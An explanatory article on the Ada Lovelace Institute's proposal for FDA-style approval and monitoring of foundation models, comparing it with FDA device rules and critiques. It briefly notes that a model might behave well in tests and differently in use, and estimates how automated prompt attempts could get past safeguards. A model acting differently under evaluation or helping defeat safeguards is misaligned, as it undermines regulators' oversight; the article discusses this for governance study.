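# Safe before sale: the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal for FDA-style approval of foundation models

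## What is "Safe before sale", and what does it take from the FDA?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) is a discussion paper on regulating foundation models, which are AI models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies build products on. The institute is a London research body established in 2018 by the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust. Merlin Stein, then a doctoral student at the University of Oxford, and Connor Dunlop, the institute's lead on European Union policy, wrote the paper. They ask what a regulator of foundation models could learn from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that oversees food, drugs and medical devices. They conclude that much of the FDA's method would carry over, including evidence before release, monitoring afterwards, and an agency with the power to demand information from developers.

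Comparisons with the FDA were already common when the paper came out in December 2023. In May of that year, the AI researcher Gary Marcus told a US Senate hearing that his first priority would be a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread deployment. Fellow researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio also called for FDA-style oversight of new models. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, asked the public how to hold AI developers to account, 43 submissions mentioned the FDA as an inspiration. But hardly anyone had worked out which FDA procedures would suit a general-purpose model, or when in its development they would apply, and Stein and Dunlop set out to do that.

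"Safe before sale" does not try to show that the FDA's approach is the best one available for AI, and it leaves open whether AI needs a new agency of its own. It also does not cover international governance, the politics of the FDA, or the regulation of AI in medicine.

*Safe before sale* draws on a literature review and 20 interviews. Three were with AI laboratories, two with outside evaluators and auditors, nine with civil society organisations and six with experts on medical software regulation, including former FDA leaders. Stein and Dunlop acknowledge that the sample is small and that many of the interviewees may strongly support an FDA model. Ten of the 20 did not agree to be named, so readers cannot judge the extent of that support. The interviews are therefore weak evidence that experts in general endorse the idea. They are more useful on how the FDA works, because readers can check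 much of the paper against the agency's own publications.

### The comparison is with medical software

Stein and Dunlop mainly compare foundation models with Class III medical software, which falls in the FDA's highest risk class for devices, though they also borrow some things from the drug process. The FDA's *Step 1*, part of a guide to device development, sets out the three classes. Class I devices, such as oxygen masks, pose the least risk and need only general controls like good manufacturing practice and record-keeping. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which can include performance standards and tests specific to the device. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, usually sustain life, sit inside the body or could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Manufacturers must prove that these devices are safe and effective before selling them, a requirement called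 pre-market approval.

Very little medical software goes through this process. In a footnote, Stein and Dunlop put the Class III share at about 2 per cent, but one of the two studies they cite, *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices in the USA* (2021), covers only AI-based devices, so the figure may not hold for medical software as a whole. That study identified 222 such devices in the United States and found that few counted as high-risk. According to *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, 92 per cent of the 222 reached the market through a route called 510(k), and 1 per cent through pre-market approval. Of 952 AI devices the FDA had listed by mid-2024, 925 came through 510(k) and four through pre-market approval, according to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*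 (March 2026).

Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer gets clearance by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The FDA's *Step 3* defines this as having the same intended use and the same technological characteristics. The manufacturer supports the comparison with evidence but, unlike a Class III applicant, does not have to make an independent case for safety and effectiveness.

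Stein and Dunlop model their proposal on the FDA's most demanding process, which the agency has applied to only a handful of AI products. They chose it because they judge foundation models to be at least as complex as Class III devices, more novel, and potentially as dangerous. But the FDA's long list of authorised AI devices is weak evidence that strict approval works for software, since nearly all of them went through a less demanding process.

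### The five steps, and a machine that takes blood

Stein and Dunlop illustrate the process with an invented product, a neural network that learns from images to spot a suitable vein and then guides a human or robotic arm to it to take blood. They follow it through five steps, and say they have merged the drug and device routes for simplicity. The FDA's *Learn About Drug and Device Approvals* gives both routes the same five steps but cautions that the processes differ within them, and in a few places those differences matter.

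The first step is discovery and development. The developer identifies the product's risk class, which determines how much evidence it will need later. It tests the model internally during training and records its data and algorithms in a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for controlling design, testing and changes. It can also approach the FDA early. Under the FDA's *PMA Review Process*, an applicant for pre-market approval may ask for a meeting to establish what kind of scientific evidence the agency will want. The FDA replies in writing within 30 days, and the reply binds the agency unless following it would harm public health.

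Stein and Dunlop suppose that their invented software would fall into Class III. On 19 August 2026, the FDA authorised a real machine, Vitestro's Aletta robot, which finds a vein with near-infrared light and ultrasound, inserts the needle and puts on the bandage. One phlebotomist, a person trained to draw blood, can oversee three of the robots at once. The Aletta does more on its own than the invented software would, yet the FDA used the De Novo pathway, which is for new types of device with low to moderate risk.

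Stein and Dunlop's supposition was partly right. According to FDA guidance on the De Novo pathway, a new type of device falls into Class III automatically, whatever its risk, because nothing comparable is on the market. That pathway can then move it to a lower class. The blood-taking software would therefore start in Class III but probably would not stay there. MedTech Dive reported that the special controls that came with the Aletta's authorisation also let later blood-drawing robots use the 510(k) route, so they can expect a lighter review than the Aletta had.

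The second step, pre-clinical research, addresses basic safety questions before any person is exposed. Stein and Dunlop describe it as animal testing and conclude that software like theirs could usually skip it. Their description is closer to the step for drugs. For devices, researchers in the FDA's *Step 2* build a prototype and test it in the laboratory before human use, and a machine that steers a needle would surely need that.

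In the third step, clinical research, the developer tests the product on people. It writes a protocol, submits it to an institutional review board for ethical review, and must get the FDA to approve the design. The two sides agree in advance on endpoints, the outcomes used to judge safety and benefit. A drug then goes through three phases, the first with fewer than 100 participants and the last with up to 3,000. The developers of the blood-taking software ask to run simpler observational studies instead of randomised trials. The FDA agrees, and they test the software at 15 sites with 50 patients each, aiming to prove 98 per cent accuracy and shorter waiting times. They report no significant adverse events, the FDA's term for harms or suspected harms from a product.

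With one attempt per patient, 98 per cent accuracy across 750 patients allows for 15 failures. Even if nobody in a trial of that size comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as one in 250, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Approval on such evidence is a reasonable bet, but the evidence cannot settle whether the product causes rare harms, so the process continues after the product goes on sale.

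The FDA's review is the fourth step and comes before that. The developer gives the FDA the trial data, an analysis of benefits and risks, and a statement of intended uses and limits. It also submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the updates it may later make to the software without fresh approval. For Class III devices, the FDA has 180 days for its review from the day it receives an application that it accepts as complete enough to consider. It must decide whether the application is complete enough within the first 45 days, and it may extend the review by up to 180 more days if the applicant sends significant new data. According to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, the median for AI devices on this route was 349 days, compared with 134 days for 510(k). The agency audits the clinical data, and it may refuse approval to a company that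 does not let FDA staff inspect the factory and copy the records.

An outside panel of experts generally also reviews a first-of-its-kind device. Stein and Dunlop write that the FDA may delegate the approval decision to such a panel, but according to the FDA's *Step 4*, the panel only makes a recommendation to the agency, which then decides.

The last step is post-market monitoring, in which the FDA collects evidence about a product in use and can act on it, for example by issuing a recall. In the invented case, someone reports a safety incident with the blood-taking software, and the FDA inspects the company's facilities and internal emails. Every six months it also examines a 1 per cent sample of patient data and interviews patients and staff at a randomly chosen site. The inspection after an incident fits the FDA's guide *Step 5*, which describes routine and problem-driven inspections,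 some unannounced. The guide also covers reports of problems from manufacturers, health professionals and consumers, and a network of 350 health care providers recruited by the FDA to report serious injuries and deaths, but it describes nothing like the six-monthly sampling. In the FDA's account of pre-market approval, the standard conditions are adverse event reports, annual reports and a supplementary application for certain changes. The agency can add others for a particular device, so the sampling is best read as an illustration of what a regulator could do.

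### Five features that reduce risk

Stein and Dunlop draw on the interviews and the literature to identify five features of this process that they credit with reducing risk. The first is that scrutiny rises with risk and novelty. The FDA weighs how severe and how likely a harm would be, how long people would be exposed, how easily anyone would detect it, and how uncertain these estimates are. It then places its approval gates accordingly. A product may pass a gate only when the regulator accepts the evidence for it. A good gate comes after risk origination, once someone can identify the risk, and before risk proliferation, when the risk spreads beyond control. The point of proliferation is fairly easy to find for a medical device, because the harm spreads through sales.

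Continuous engagement is another of the five. FDA staff work with the developer from early planning until long after launch. For the riskiest products, they do not rely on private auditors, who may have a stake in the result. The agency also has wide access to information. It can demand trial results, patient data, the contents of the quality management system and in some cases internal emails, although it publishes only a summary of the safety and efficacy evidence.

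The developer also bears the burden of proof, and cannot sell the product without producing the evidence. A former FDA chief counsel told Stein and Dunlop that, as a result, "there is interest in educating the FDA about the technology". This is perhaps the cleverest part of the arrangement, because a regulator nearly always knows less about a new product than the company that made it, and here the company loses money for as long as that remains true.

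The fifth feature, a balance of safety with access, is more political. Stein and Dunlop give the example of software that controls a patient's oxygen slightly less well than a professional would, but may still be worth approving if it saves enough staff time to bring the treatment to more people. The FDA also offers shorter routes for products that resemble familiar ones, and it approves some drugs with severe risks because their benefits are large. In their account, the agency builds the reputation that lets it keep its powers by giving the public access to products that are mostly safe.

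Stein and Dunlop argue that no single feature would be enough and that the five together keep drugs and devices safe "in most cases". They don't try to measure what each one contributes. For support, they cite an article by Andrew Kolodny on how FDA failures contributed to the opioid crisis, which supports the qualifier "in most cases" more than the rest of the claim.

### How the FDA got its powers

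The FDA did not start out with these powers. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 prohibited interstate trade in adulterated and misbranded products, but it did not require anyone to prove that a drug was safe. Between 1930 and 1937, several attempts to give the agency more authority failed in Congress. In 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing an untested and toxic solvent, killed more than 100 people. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following year. Manufacturers then had to apply to the FDA with proof of a drug's safety before they could market it, according to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that has also studied the FDA as a model for AI.

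Thalidomide led to the next change in the law. Doctors in other countries prescribed the drug to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused deformities in some 20,000 children worldwide, by Stein and Dunlop's figures. The FDA had refused to approve the drug, and this refusal established the agency's reputation. In 1962 Congress amended the Act to require manufacturers to supply substantial evidence that a new drug worked, as well as evidence that it was safe.

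These stories are all about drugs, and Stein and Dunlop's history leaves out the law that matters most for Class III devices, the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. That law created the automatic rule that applied to the Aletta. According to the FDA, any device that was not on the market before 28 May 1976 starts in Class III and needs pre-market approval until the agency moves it to a lower class. This may be the most interesting rule in the system for anyone thinking about AI, because it puts an unfamiliar product in the strictest class by default and leaves the developer to argue for a lower one.

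Congress strengthened the FDA in response to severe harm, and Stein and Dunlop want governments to require approval for foundation models before anything comparable happens.

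## How would approval and monitoring of foundation models work?

Suppose a company plans to train a large model that writes text and code, and to sell access to other businesses. An electricity supplier will later want to use the model to help run its grid. Under the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal, a regulator would learn of the model before training began, decide whether the company could release it, and monitor it after release.

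Stein and Dunlop set out five principles and 16 recommendations. Under the principles, evaluators should examine models throughout the supply chain, in more depth where the risk is greater. Regulators should judge the critical safety evidence themselves, with help from outside auditors, and both should be independent of the companies they examine. Evaluators and civil society groups should have structured access to models, which means controlled access for selected people instead of general release. Developers should need approval before release and should bear the burden of proof.

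### Before and during training

The company would first have to tell the regulator about its planned training run. This step is modelled on the FDA's early consultations, called pre-submissions. Stein and Dunlop worry about how little governments know at this stage. ChatGPT's release caught governments off guard, and schools and universities had to work out how to handle machine-written homework.

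A company might train a model without giving notice, so regulators would also keep a register of advanced chips and update it whenever the chips changed hands. Cloud providers would check the identity of customers who ordered huge amounts of computing power. The register is based on the FDA's Unique Device Identifiers, codes that help the agency trace a medical device when something goes wrong. The comparison is loose because the FDA's codes identify the finished product, not the equipment used to make it. Regulators could use the register to detect an undeclared training run, but they would learn little from it about the resulting model.

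The company would also document its data and its model, much as a device maker does in its quality management system. A public description would cover what the data contain, where the company collected them and under what licence. Regulators or researchers could examine the data under tight security. The model's documentation would include a risk assessment and an evaluation of what the model can do.

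The company must give notice and keep records, but it doesn't need approval until it wants to release the model.

### The decision before release

Once the model is ready, the company would test it, partly by red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. It would have to report the findings to the regulator, as medical developers must report adverse events. Compulsory third-party audits would follow. An audit can test a single hypothesis, for instance that the model performs worse for some groups of users, and Stein and Dunlop liken this to a trial with an agreed endpoint. The company might also test the model in a sandbox, a small trial in real-world conditions under the regulator's supervision. This is their counterpart to a clinical trial, though they recommend only that regulators consider it.

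The regulator would decide based on all this evidence. In uncertain cases, it would consult a committee of independent experts with industry and consumer representatives, as the FDA does, and perhaps a panel or jury of members of the public.

The threat of refusal gives the process its force. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), drug companies have a strong motive to comply because they cannot enter the market without approval, whereas large technology firms often treat fines as a routine business expense.

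But a regulator needs criteria for refusing approval, and in 2023 there was no established standard for safe development of foundation models. Stein and Dunlop would therefore start with strong transparency requirements, lighter approval requirements and "exploratory" evidence, gathered without a fixed pass mark. The regulator would learn from each case, set fixed thresholds once it had agreed benchmarks, and update them through binding guidance rather than wait for new laws. Until enough auditors or sandboxes exist, it could restrict a model to structured access, for instance by vetted researchers. Stein and Dunlop compare this with the FDA's approach to gene editing, which allows only small, narrow trials at first.

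Light approval would let our company release its model to the public while the regulator was still learning, whereas structured access would keep the model from the public for that very reason. The FDA puts unfamiliar devices in its strictest class by default, which is closer to structured access, but Stein and Dunlop leave the choice open.

Without a fixed threshold for safety, developers cannot know in advance what proof will be enough. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, makes this complaint about the model evaluations the White House has since set up: "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release".

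Stein and Dunlop also leave open which models would need approval. They don't say how large a "large" training run is, or whether every foundation model should face the same process. They suggest sorting models into tiers, partly by criteria that could be known before release, such as how general the model is, how the company will distribute it and how easily others could adapt it. Other criteria are the number of users, the number of applications built on the model and how often people query it. Those figures don't exist for a new model, so they could be used to move it into a stricter tier later, but not to decide whether it needed approval in the first place.

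### Why the main gate sits just before release

An approval gate has to come after a risk arises but before it spreads. Stein and Dunlop give two examples of how much harder those two points are to find for a foundation model than for a medical device.

If a model reinforces racial stereotypes, for example, the bias may come from the training data, the way the developer cleaned the data, choices made in building the model, or users' prompts. No single check would catch all of these, so *Safe before sale* recommends testing for bias at several points in the supply chain.

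Their other example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal personal information. After reports that people were using OpenAI's GPT-4 to write code for phishing, Stein and Dunlop asked whether the risk began in training, when the model learned to write code in general, or after release, when it answered requests that suited a phishing operation. The ability could then have spread through a public chatbot, other companies' applications or a leak of the model.

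*Safe before sale* puts the main approval gate just before release because that is "the most obvious point at which risks can proliferate". The regulator would not see every risk at that point, but it would be dealing with one developer and one model, whereas after release it might have to deal with thousands of applications.

The AI Now Institute (2024), by contrast, argues that the FDA's approach is best suited to finished applications, where a regulator can check whether a product is safe and effective for a known use. It warns that identifying all the possible harms of a foundation model in advance may be intractable, and suggests that financial regulation, which focuses on systemic risk, may be a better guide. It would still require developers to document their foundation models so that others could evaluate the applications built on them.

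If an employer uses our model to screen job applicants, a regulator can learn far more about bias by testing the screening software than by testing the model alone. But a criminal who uses the model for phishing won't seek approval, so to address that risk before it spreads, a regulator has to regulate the developer, even with incomplete evidence.

Requiring approval at the point of sale also leaves a gap before release, when thieves could steal a model and the company's own staff could already be using it. Stein and Dunlop's *Safe beyond sale* (2024), a follow-up article, acknowledges that many harms can't be reliably anticipated before a model is used, whether inside or outside the company. Approval at the point of sale does nothing about internal use, and the earlier duties to give notice and keep records would not prevent it.

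### A second gate for critical uses

If the regulator approves the model and the electricity supplier then wants to connect it to its grid, the model would need further approval from the energy regulator. Stein and Dunlop take this requirement from the FDA's treatment of commercial off-the-shelf software, which needs additional approval before a manufacturer builds it into a high-risk medical system, unless it already has approval for that context.

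The supplier would assess whether the model was safe to deploy in the grid and what safeguards it needed. If it found the model safe, it would also assess the possible effects on society. The developer would have to share information for these assessments. Stein and Dunlop expect the energy regulator's process to be "substantially easier" for a model that had passed the first gate, and acknowledge such regulators may need more money and powers to run it.

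How much easier the energy regulator's review would be depends on how much of the earlier evidence still applied. The regulator could reuse the record of the training data and perhaps the tests of the model's ability to write malicious code. It would still have to find out how the model behaved when it was connected to the supplier's systems and tired staff relied on it at night, which is probably harder.

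For applications in general, Stein and Dunlop want providers to tell users which foundation model the application uses, roughly how the system works, and whether they can opt out or deal with a human. They draw on the FDA's concern with "software of unknown provenance", meaning software whose development process or safety properties are unknown.

### After release

One-off checks are easy to game. Stein and Dunlop cite Volkswagen, which installed software to defeat emissions tests. They expect the problem to be worse with AI because developers and their customers keep changing models after release.

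If our model recommended switching off the wrong power line and an engineer noticed in time, the supplier would report the near miss. The developer would have an easy way to receive such complaints, and would have to correct the fault where it could and report serious incidents to the regulator. This draws on MedWatch, the FDA's programme for reporting adverse events, and on the network of health care providers the FDA recruits to report on devices. Members of the public could also complain to an AI ombudsman, who would record harms, and they would have legal routes to redress. Developers would build in ways to detect AI-generated content, to help people recognise it and researchers study its effects.

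Stein and Dunlop support incident reporting by pointing to aviation, where the risk of death fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008 while the industry monitored and documented incidents. Other safety improvements could account for some of that fall. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) are more cautious in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, writing that accident investigation sharply reduced deaths in transport, but only in high-income countries, and that incident reports in health care work best when standard corrective actions follow. Companies may also under-report, so *Safe before sale* suggests penalties and published examples of what to look out for, like those UK regulators provide for medical software.

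Incident reports also depend on somebody noticing the harm. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop therefore want governments to combine these reports with information on a model's adoption and use. Governments could ask for the volume of use by industry and region, the purpose of requests, and how far applications let a model use tools such as a web browser. This information might show that many employers screen applicants with the same few systems. If one of them were biased, it could shut the same people out of many jobs, and no single employer's incident report would reveal the pattern.

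Collecting such data raises privacy concerns because people put personal matters into their prompts. Stein and Dunlop warn in their follow-up article that government scanning of conversations with AI would limit political freedom. Totals by industry would be less intrusive but less useful for explaining why a particular harm occurred.

#### Changes to the model

Stein and Dunlop would borrow the FDA's predetermined change control plan. Our company would declare the modifications it expected to make, and a substantial change outside the plan would trigger new checks, such as another audit or more red teaming. To avoid these checks, a company has reason to describe a big change as a small one. Stein and Dunlop cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a case in which a company under-reported changes to avoid costs such as retraining.

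This arrangement suits models that a developer updates in separate versions, because each update produces a new version to check. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes deployed models as working this way, with the developer training, evaluating and then releasing each new version. If models learned continuously from their users, as the title anticipates, the model in use could gradually diverge from the version the regulator had approved without anyone deciding to change it.

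#### Investigation and withdrawal

Complaints or monitoring data could lead the regulator to order an audit, as concerns about a drug or device do at the FDA. The regulator could inspect the company's premises and demand evidence. The law would protect whistleblowers, including employees, auditors and others who suspected a breach. If the regulator's suspicions about the grid model proved correct, the developer and the electricity supplier would have to restrict, suspend or retire it, the equivalent of an FDA recall. Cloud companies and websites that host models would have to remove dangerous ones or report those they could not remove.

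Our company could withdraw its model, because it sells access to a model on computers it controls and can change the model or switch it off. Withdrawal would be harder if the company had published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Other people could then keep copies on their own machines, and Stein and colleagues note that even collecting data on the use of such models would be difficult at scale. Stein and Dunlop list the feasibility of recalls among their open questions. The decision before release matters more for open-weight models, because the regulator may not be able to act effectively afterwards.

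*Safe before sale* also recommends that governments clarify who is legally liable when a model causes harm, but it doesn't specify how developers, hosts and application providers should share the liability.

### Who pays the regulator, and who advises it?

Stein and Dunlop want any AI regulator to have at least as much funding as the regulators of nuclear power, aviation or medicines. They cite two UK regulators: the Civil Aviation Authority, which has revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which has around £90 million and 700 staff. An agency for the whole European Union would need far more. Part of the money would come from mandatory fees on developers above a certain size. By their figures, such fees covered about half of the FDA's budget of around $8 billion in 2023, and 80 per cent of the budget of the European Medicines Agency (EMA),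 which evaluates medicines for the European Union.

*Safe before sale* argues that fees make a regulator's income stable and independent of political decisions. The FDA's experience gives this little support, because Congress decides each year how much the agency may collect and spend in fees, as well as how much it gets from taxpayers (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to the FDA, fees made up 49 per cent of its budget of about $7 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. The National Law Review reports that the share has since reached a record of nearly 51 per cent, and that the four main fee programmes will all expire by the end of the 2027 fiscal year unless Congress renews them.

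Fees may also tie the regulator to the industry. Stein and Dunlop themselves cite research which found that oversight uncovers more problems, and more significant ones, when it does not depend on industry for expertise or funding. That research is about auditing, and a company that dislikes its auditor may be able to hire another, but it cannot take a compulsory fee to a different regulator. Still, an agency that gets half its income from an industry has a reason to keep it satisfied. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication on medicines, calls the FDA's fees "inherently corrupting" and argues that taxpayer funding should replace them entirely.

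Expertise is the other source of dependence. Stein and Dunlop write that about a quarter of the people on the FDA's advisory committees had a conflict of interest in "the past five years", but the article they cite is from 2008. Members with conflicts are not supposed to take part, but the FDA has regularly waived the rule because it needed their knowledge. Consultants can have conflicts too. McKinsey advised the agency on opioid policy while drug companies were paying the firm to help sell opioids. The AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns that similar oversight of AI could lead to "check-box certification" and to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates.

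Stein and Dunlop look mainly to the EMA for a remedy. They report that its board members and experts may not have financial or other interests in the industry they oversee, and that the agency publishes their CVs and declarations of interest, along with a risk level for each expert. These rules don't reduce the agency's dependence on fees, which is greater at the EMA than at the FDA.

Adding patients or consumers to committees is a less reliable safeguard than it looks. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, a study of FDA committee meetings from 2013 to 2022, found that some of these representatives belonged to groups that took money from drug companies, and the connection was sometimes not disclosed at the meeting. An AI regulator would need to apply its disclosure rules to everyone on its committees.

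A regulator with enough in-house expertise would rely less on outside advisers. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, including those for aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and medical software, to work out which tests a government should run itself. It recommends that public bodies be directly involved in tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security, especially where testers need to look inside the model or handle sensitive information. Private auditors, under public supervision, could check a company's management and security and run standard benchmarks. A company should choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. For our model, government staff would test whether it can help with cyberattacks, and a private firm could check the paperwork.

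Stein, Gandhi and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of staff for this, funded by taxpayers and industry fees. They reached the estimate by scaling the staff numbers of other regulators to an AI industry worth $25 billion. Scaling from medical device regulation gives 100 to 200 people, and scaling from nuclear cybersecurity, which employs about 40 auditors, gives 1,250 to 2,000. They describe the numbers as rough. Their study compares how the regimes divide the work, but does not measure how well each one prevents harm.

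## Can a foundation model be tested as a medical product is?

An approval gate protects the public only if the regulator knows what the product is, someone can find its harms before they spread, and test results predict what happens in real use. Drugs meet these conditions fairly well, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal depends on foundation models meeting them too, at least roughly.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether approval regulation suits the most advanced AI models. Daniel Carpenter, of Harvard University, has also written a history of the FDA's power over medicines. He and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto the product, and argue that each part strengthens the other. A company tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator sets a higher bar than the company would set for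 itself. The regulator can dictate how the company tests because the company needs the results to get its product approved. Carpenter and Ezell find that approval regulation suits these models poorly, though they think better tests and more experience could improve the fit.

### What exactly would the regulator approve?

A drug is a molecule, and a company must register it with the FDA before testing it on people in the United States. Every patient in a trial takes the same substance, so the experiences of thousands of patients are all evidence about that substance.

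The developer of a foundation model, or a customer, can fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) or place it inside software that lets it use other tools. Either change can alter the risk. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator would then struggle to say when a modified model had become a new product. It would also struggle to judge whether an incident with one version revealed anything about the others.

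The work is also divided among many companies. The business that deploys a model may make the decisions that matter most for safety, but it often lacks the developer's expertise and access to confidential information about the model. Medicine has a similar division between those who make a drug and those who prescribe it, but it also has institutional safeguards that AI mostly lacks. The AI Now Institute describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence, because they can refuse to recommend or pay for a product even after the FDA has approved it.

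The FDA also judges safety and benefit together, which is hard to do for a foundation model because it has no single purpose. With a machine that draws blood, a regulator can measure how well it does its one job and decide whether the benefit justifies the risk. The AI Now Institute argues that developers should have to show what their systems are good for as well as where they fail, and this is much easier for a finished application. The lack of a defined benefit is probably a bigger obstacle than the shifting boundaries of the product. A regulator can decide by rule that each version of a model counts as one product, but it can't determine by rule how much good the model will do.

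This matters less for some dangers. A regulator might refuse general release of a model that could help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack, whatever the model's merits.

### How much can a trial rule out?

A trial can succeed without ruling out rare serious harms. In the hypothetical trial of blood-taking software, 750 patients had no significant adverse events. Suppose that each patient independently had the same chance, *p*, of serious harm. The chance of seeing no serious harm in *n* patients is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. For small rates, that value is about 3/*n*, or one in 250 for 750 patients. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developers would need to test about 3 million patients without a single serious harm.

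These figures illustrate the limits of testing and are not estimates of how often any real model causes harm. They also slightly overstate what the trial can show. The 750 patients came from 15 sites, and patients at the same site share staff and equipment, so their results are not fully independent.

A developer can run 3 million test prompts far more easily than it can recruit 3 million patients. But a person or another program has to judge the answers, and much of the harm would happen later and elsewhere, when someone acted on what the model wrote. Even a rate of one serious harm per million requests may be too high for a popular product, since a model that handled 100 million requests a day would cause about 100 serious harms a day.

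The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble the ones in the trial, and deliberate misuse breaks this assumption. No one is trying to make a needle miss the vein, but a criminal can reword a request until the model complies and then share the wording that worked. If only one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, an attacker who automates a million random attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. A skilled attacker, who wouldn't choose prompts at random, would have a better chance.

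The assumption also fails when people use a model in new ways. If a company tests its model as a writing assistant and people use it for medical advice, the test results are little help in judging that advice. Medicine has a similar problem, since doctors prescribe drugs for purposes the FDA has not approved. But those drugs still act on the human body, and researchers know a good deal about how drugs can harm it.

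Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, which scientists have studied for decades as a side effect of drugs, so regulators know how to look for it and can estimate how likely it is. AI may cause harms that people can list but cannot assign a probability to, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. It may also cause harms that nobody has imagined. Red teaming helps less with these unimagined harms, because testers tend to try what they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

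Carpenter and Ezell raise two other difficulties. Training might lead an advanced model to behave well in tests and differently in use, and then more testing of the same kind would not help. A model may also harm people well beyond its users, even across borders, so a country with strict approval would still be exposed to models from countries without it. They therefore think international agreement on rules matters far more for AI than for medicines.

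### The FDA has the same trouble with generative AI

The FDA now faces some of these questions in its own field. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is not guidance and does not address whether the agency already has the legal powers it would need.

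Reviewers of medical software have traditionally relied on tests across a representative sample of inputs and outputs. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the FDA acknowledges that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical. It is considering a "competency-based" approach instead, inspired by how medical authorities examine and license doctors. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the two parts of this approach. Benchmarking would use standard, reusable tests to check a device's clinical knowledge and safety behaviour. Clinical confirmation would then show how the device performs with real patients or realistic cases, for example through shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal care without affecting it.

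The FDA would evaluate the final device, "and not the foundation model standing alone". This gives moderate support to the AI Now Institute's view that FDA methods suit applications better than the models they are built on. The support is only moderate because the FDA regulates medical devices and could hardly have proposed to approve general-purpose models.

#### Two axes of risk

The discussion paper places each function of a device on a grid. One axis is the software's role, which may be to provide information, direct someone towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision or act on its own. The other is how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, from limited to severe. A tool that gathers information for a patient's next appointment would normally rank lower than one that recommends an immediate change of medication.

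The grid works for medical devices because each has an intended use. A foundation model could fall almost anywhere on it, depending on who uses the model and for what.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA has not said how much scrutiny each part of the grid would bring, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III. Lenz finds a more basic gap in the FDA's paper. A manufacturer is supposed to set its pass marks in advance, based on what it designed the device to do, but the paper doesn't discuss how to do this when the same device can give many different outputs. If the FDA has no settled method for testing generative AI medical devices, a new AI regulator is unlikely to have one soon for foundation models, which have no fixed purpose.

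#### Confidential files on the underlying model

Many of these devices will run on a foundation model from another company. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the model can affect when the device refuses a request and how it formats an answer, yet the device maker may have little access to information about the model. The model's developer may also update it after the device goes on sale. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked how device makers should detect such updates and when an update should need FDA authorisation.

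Under one FDA idea, the model's developer would submit a confidential file to the agency, and device makers could cite it with the developer's permission. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to an existing arrangement for drugs. A gel capsule maker may not want to share its recipe with the drug company that buys the capsules, but the FDA needs to know what is in them.

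Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing would not amount to approval of the model and that device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves. Filing would also be voluntary, whereas Stein and Dunlop want regulators to be able to demand this kind of information. The difference matters because a developer with something to hide has the least reason to volunteer it.

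#### What the comments disagreed about

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that hospitals' and doctors' groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because they consider the companies best placed to evaluate their own tools.

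The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes as a guide to managing risk, but objects to using them to decide a device's legal class or its route to market. The Chamber says there are no objective criteria for placing a device on either axis. It also fears that sharp steps between categories would lead manufacturers to design devices with the boundaries in mind rather than the risk. It wants tests of specific tasks instead of claims about general "competency". This last request is a problem for anyone who hopes to approve foundation models, because a general-purpose model has no short list of tasks to test.

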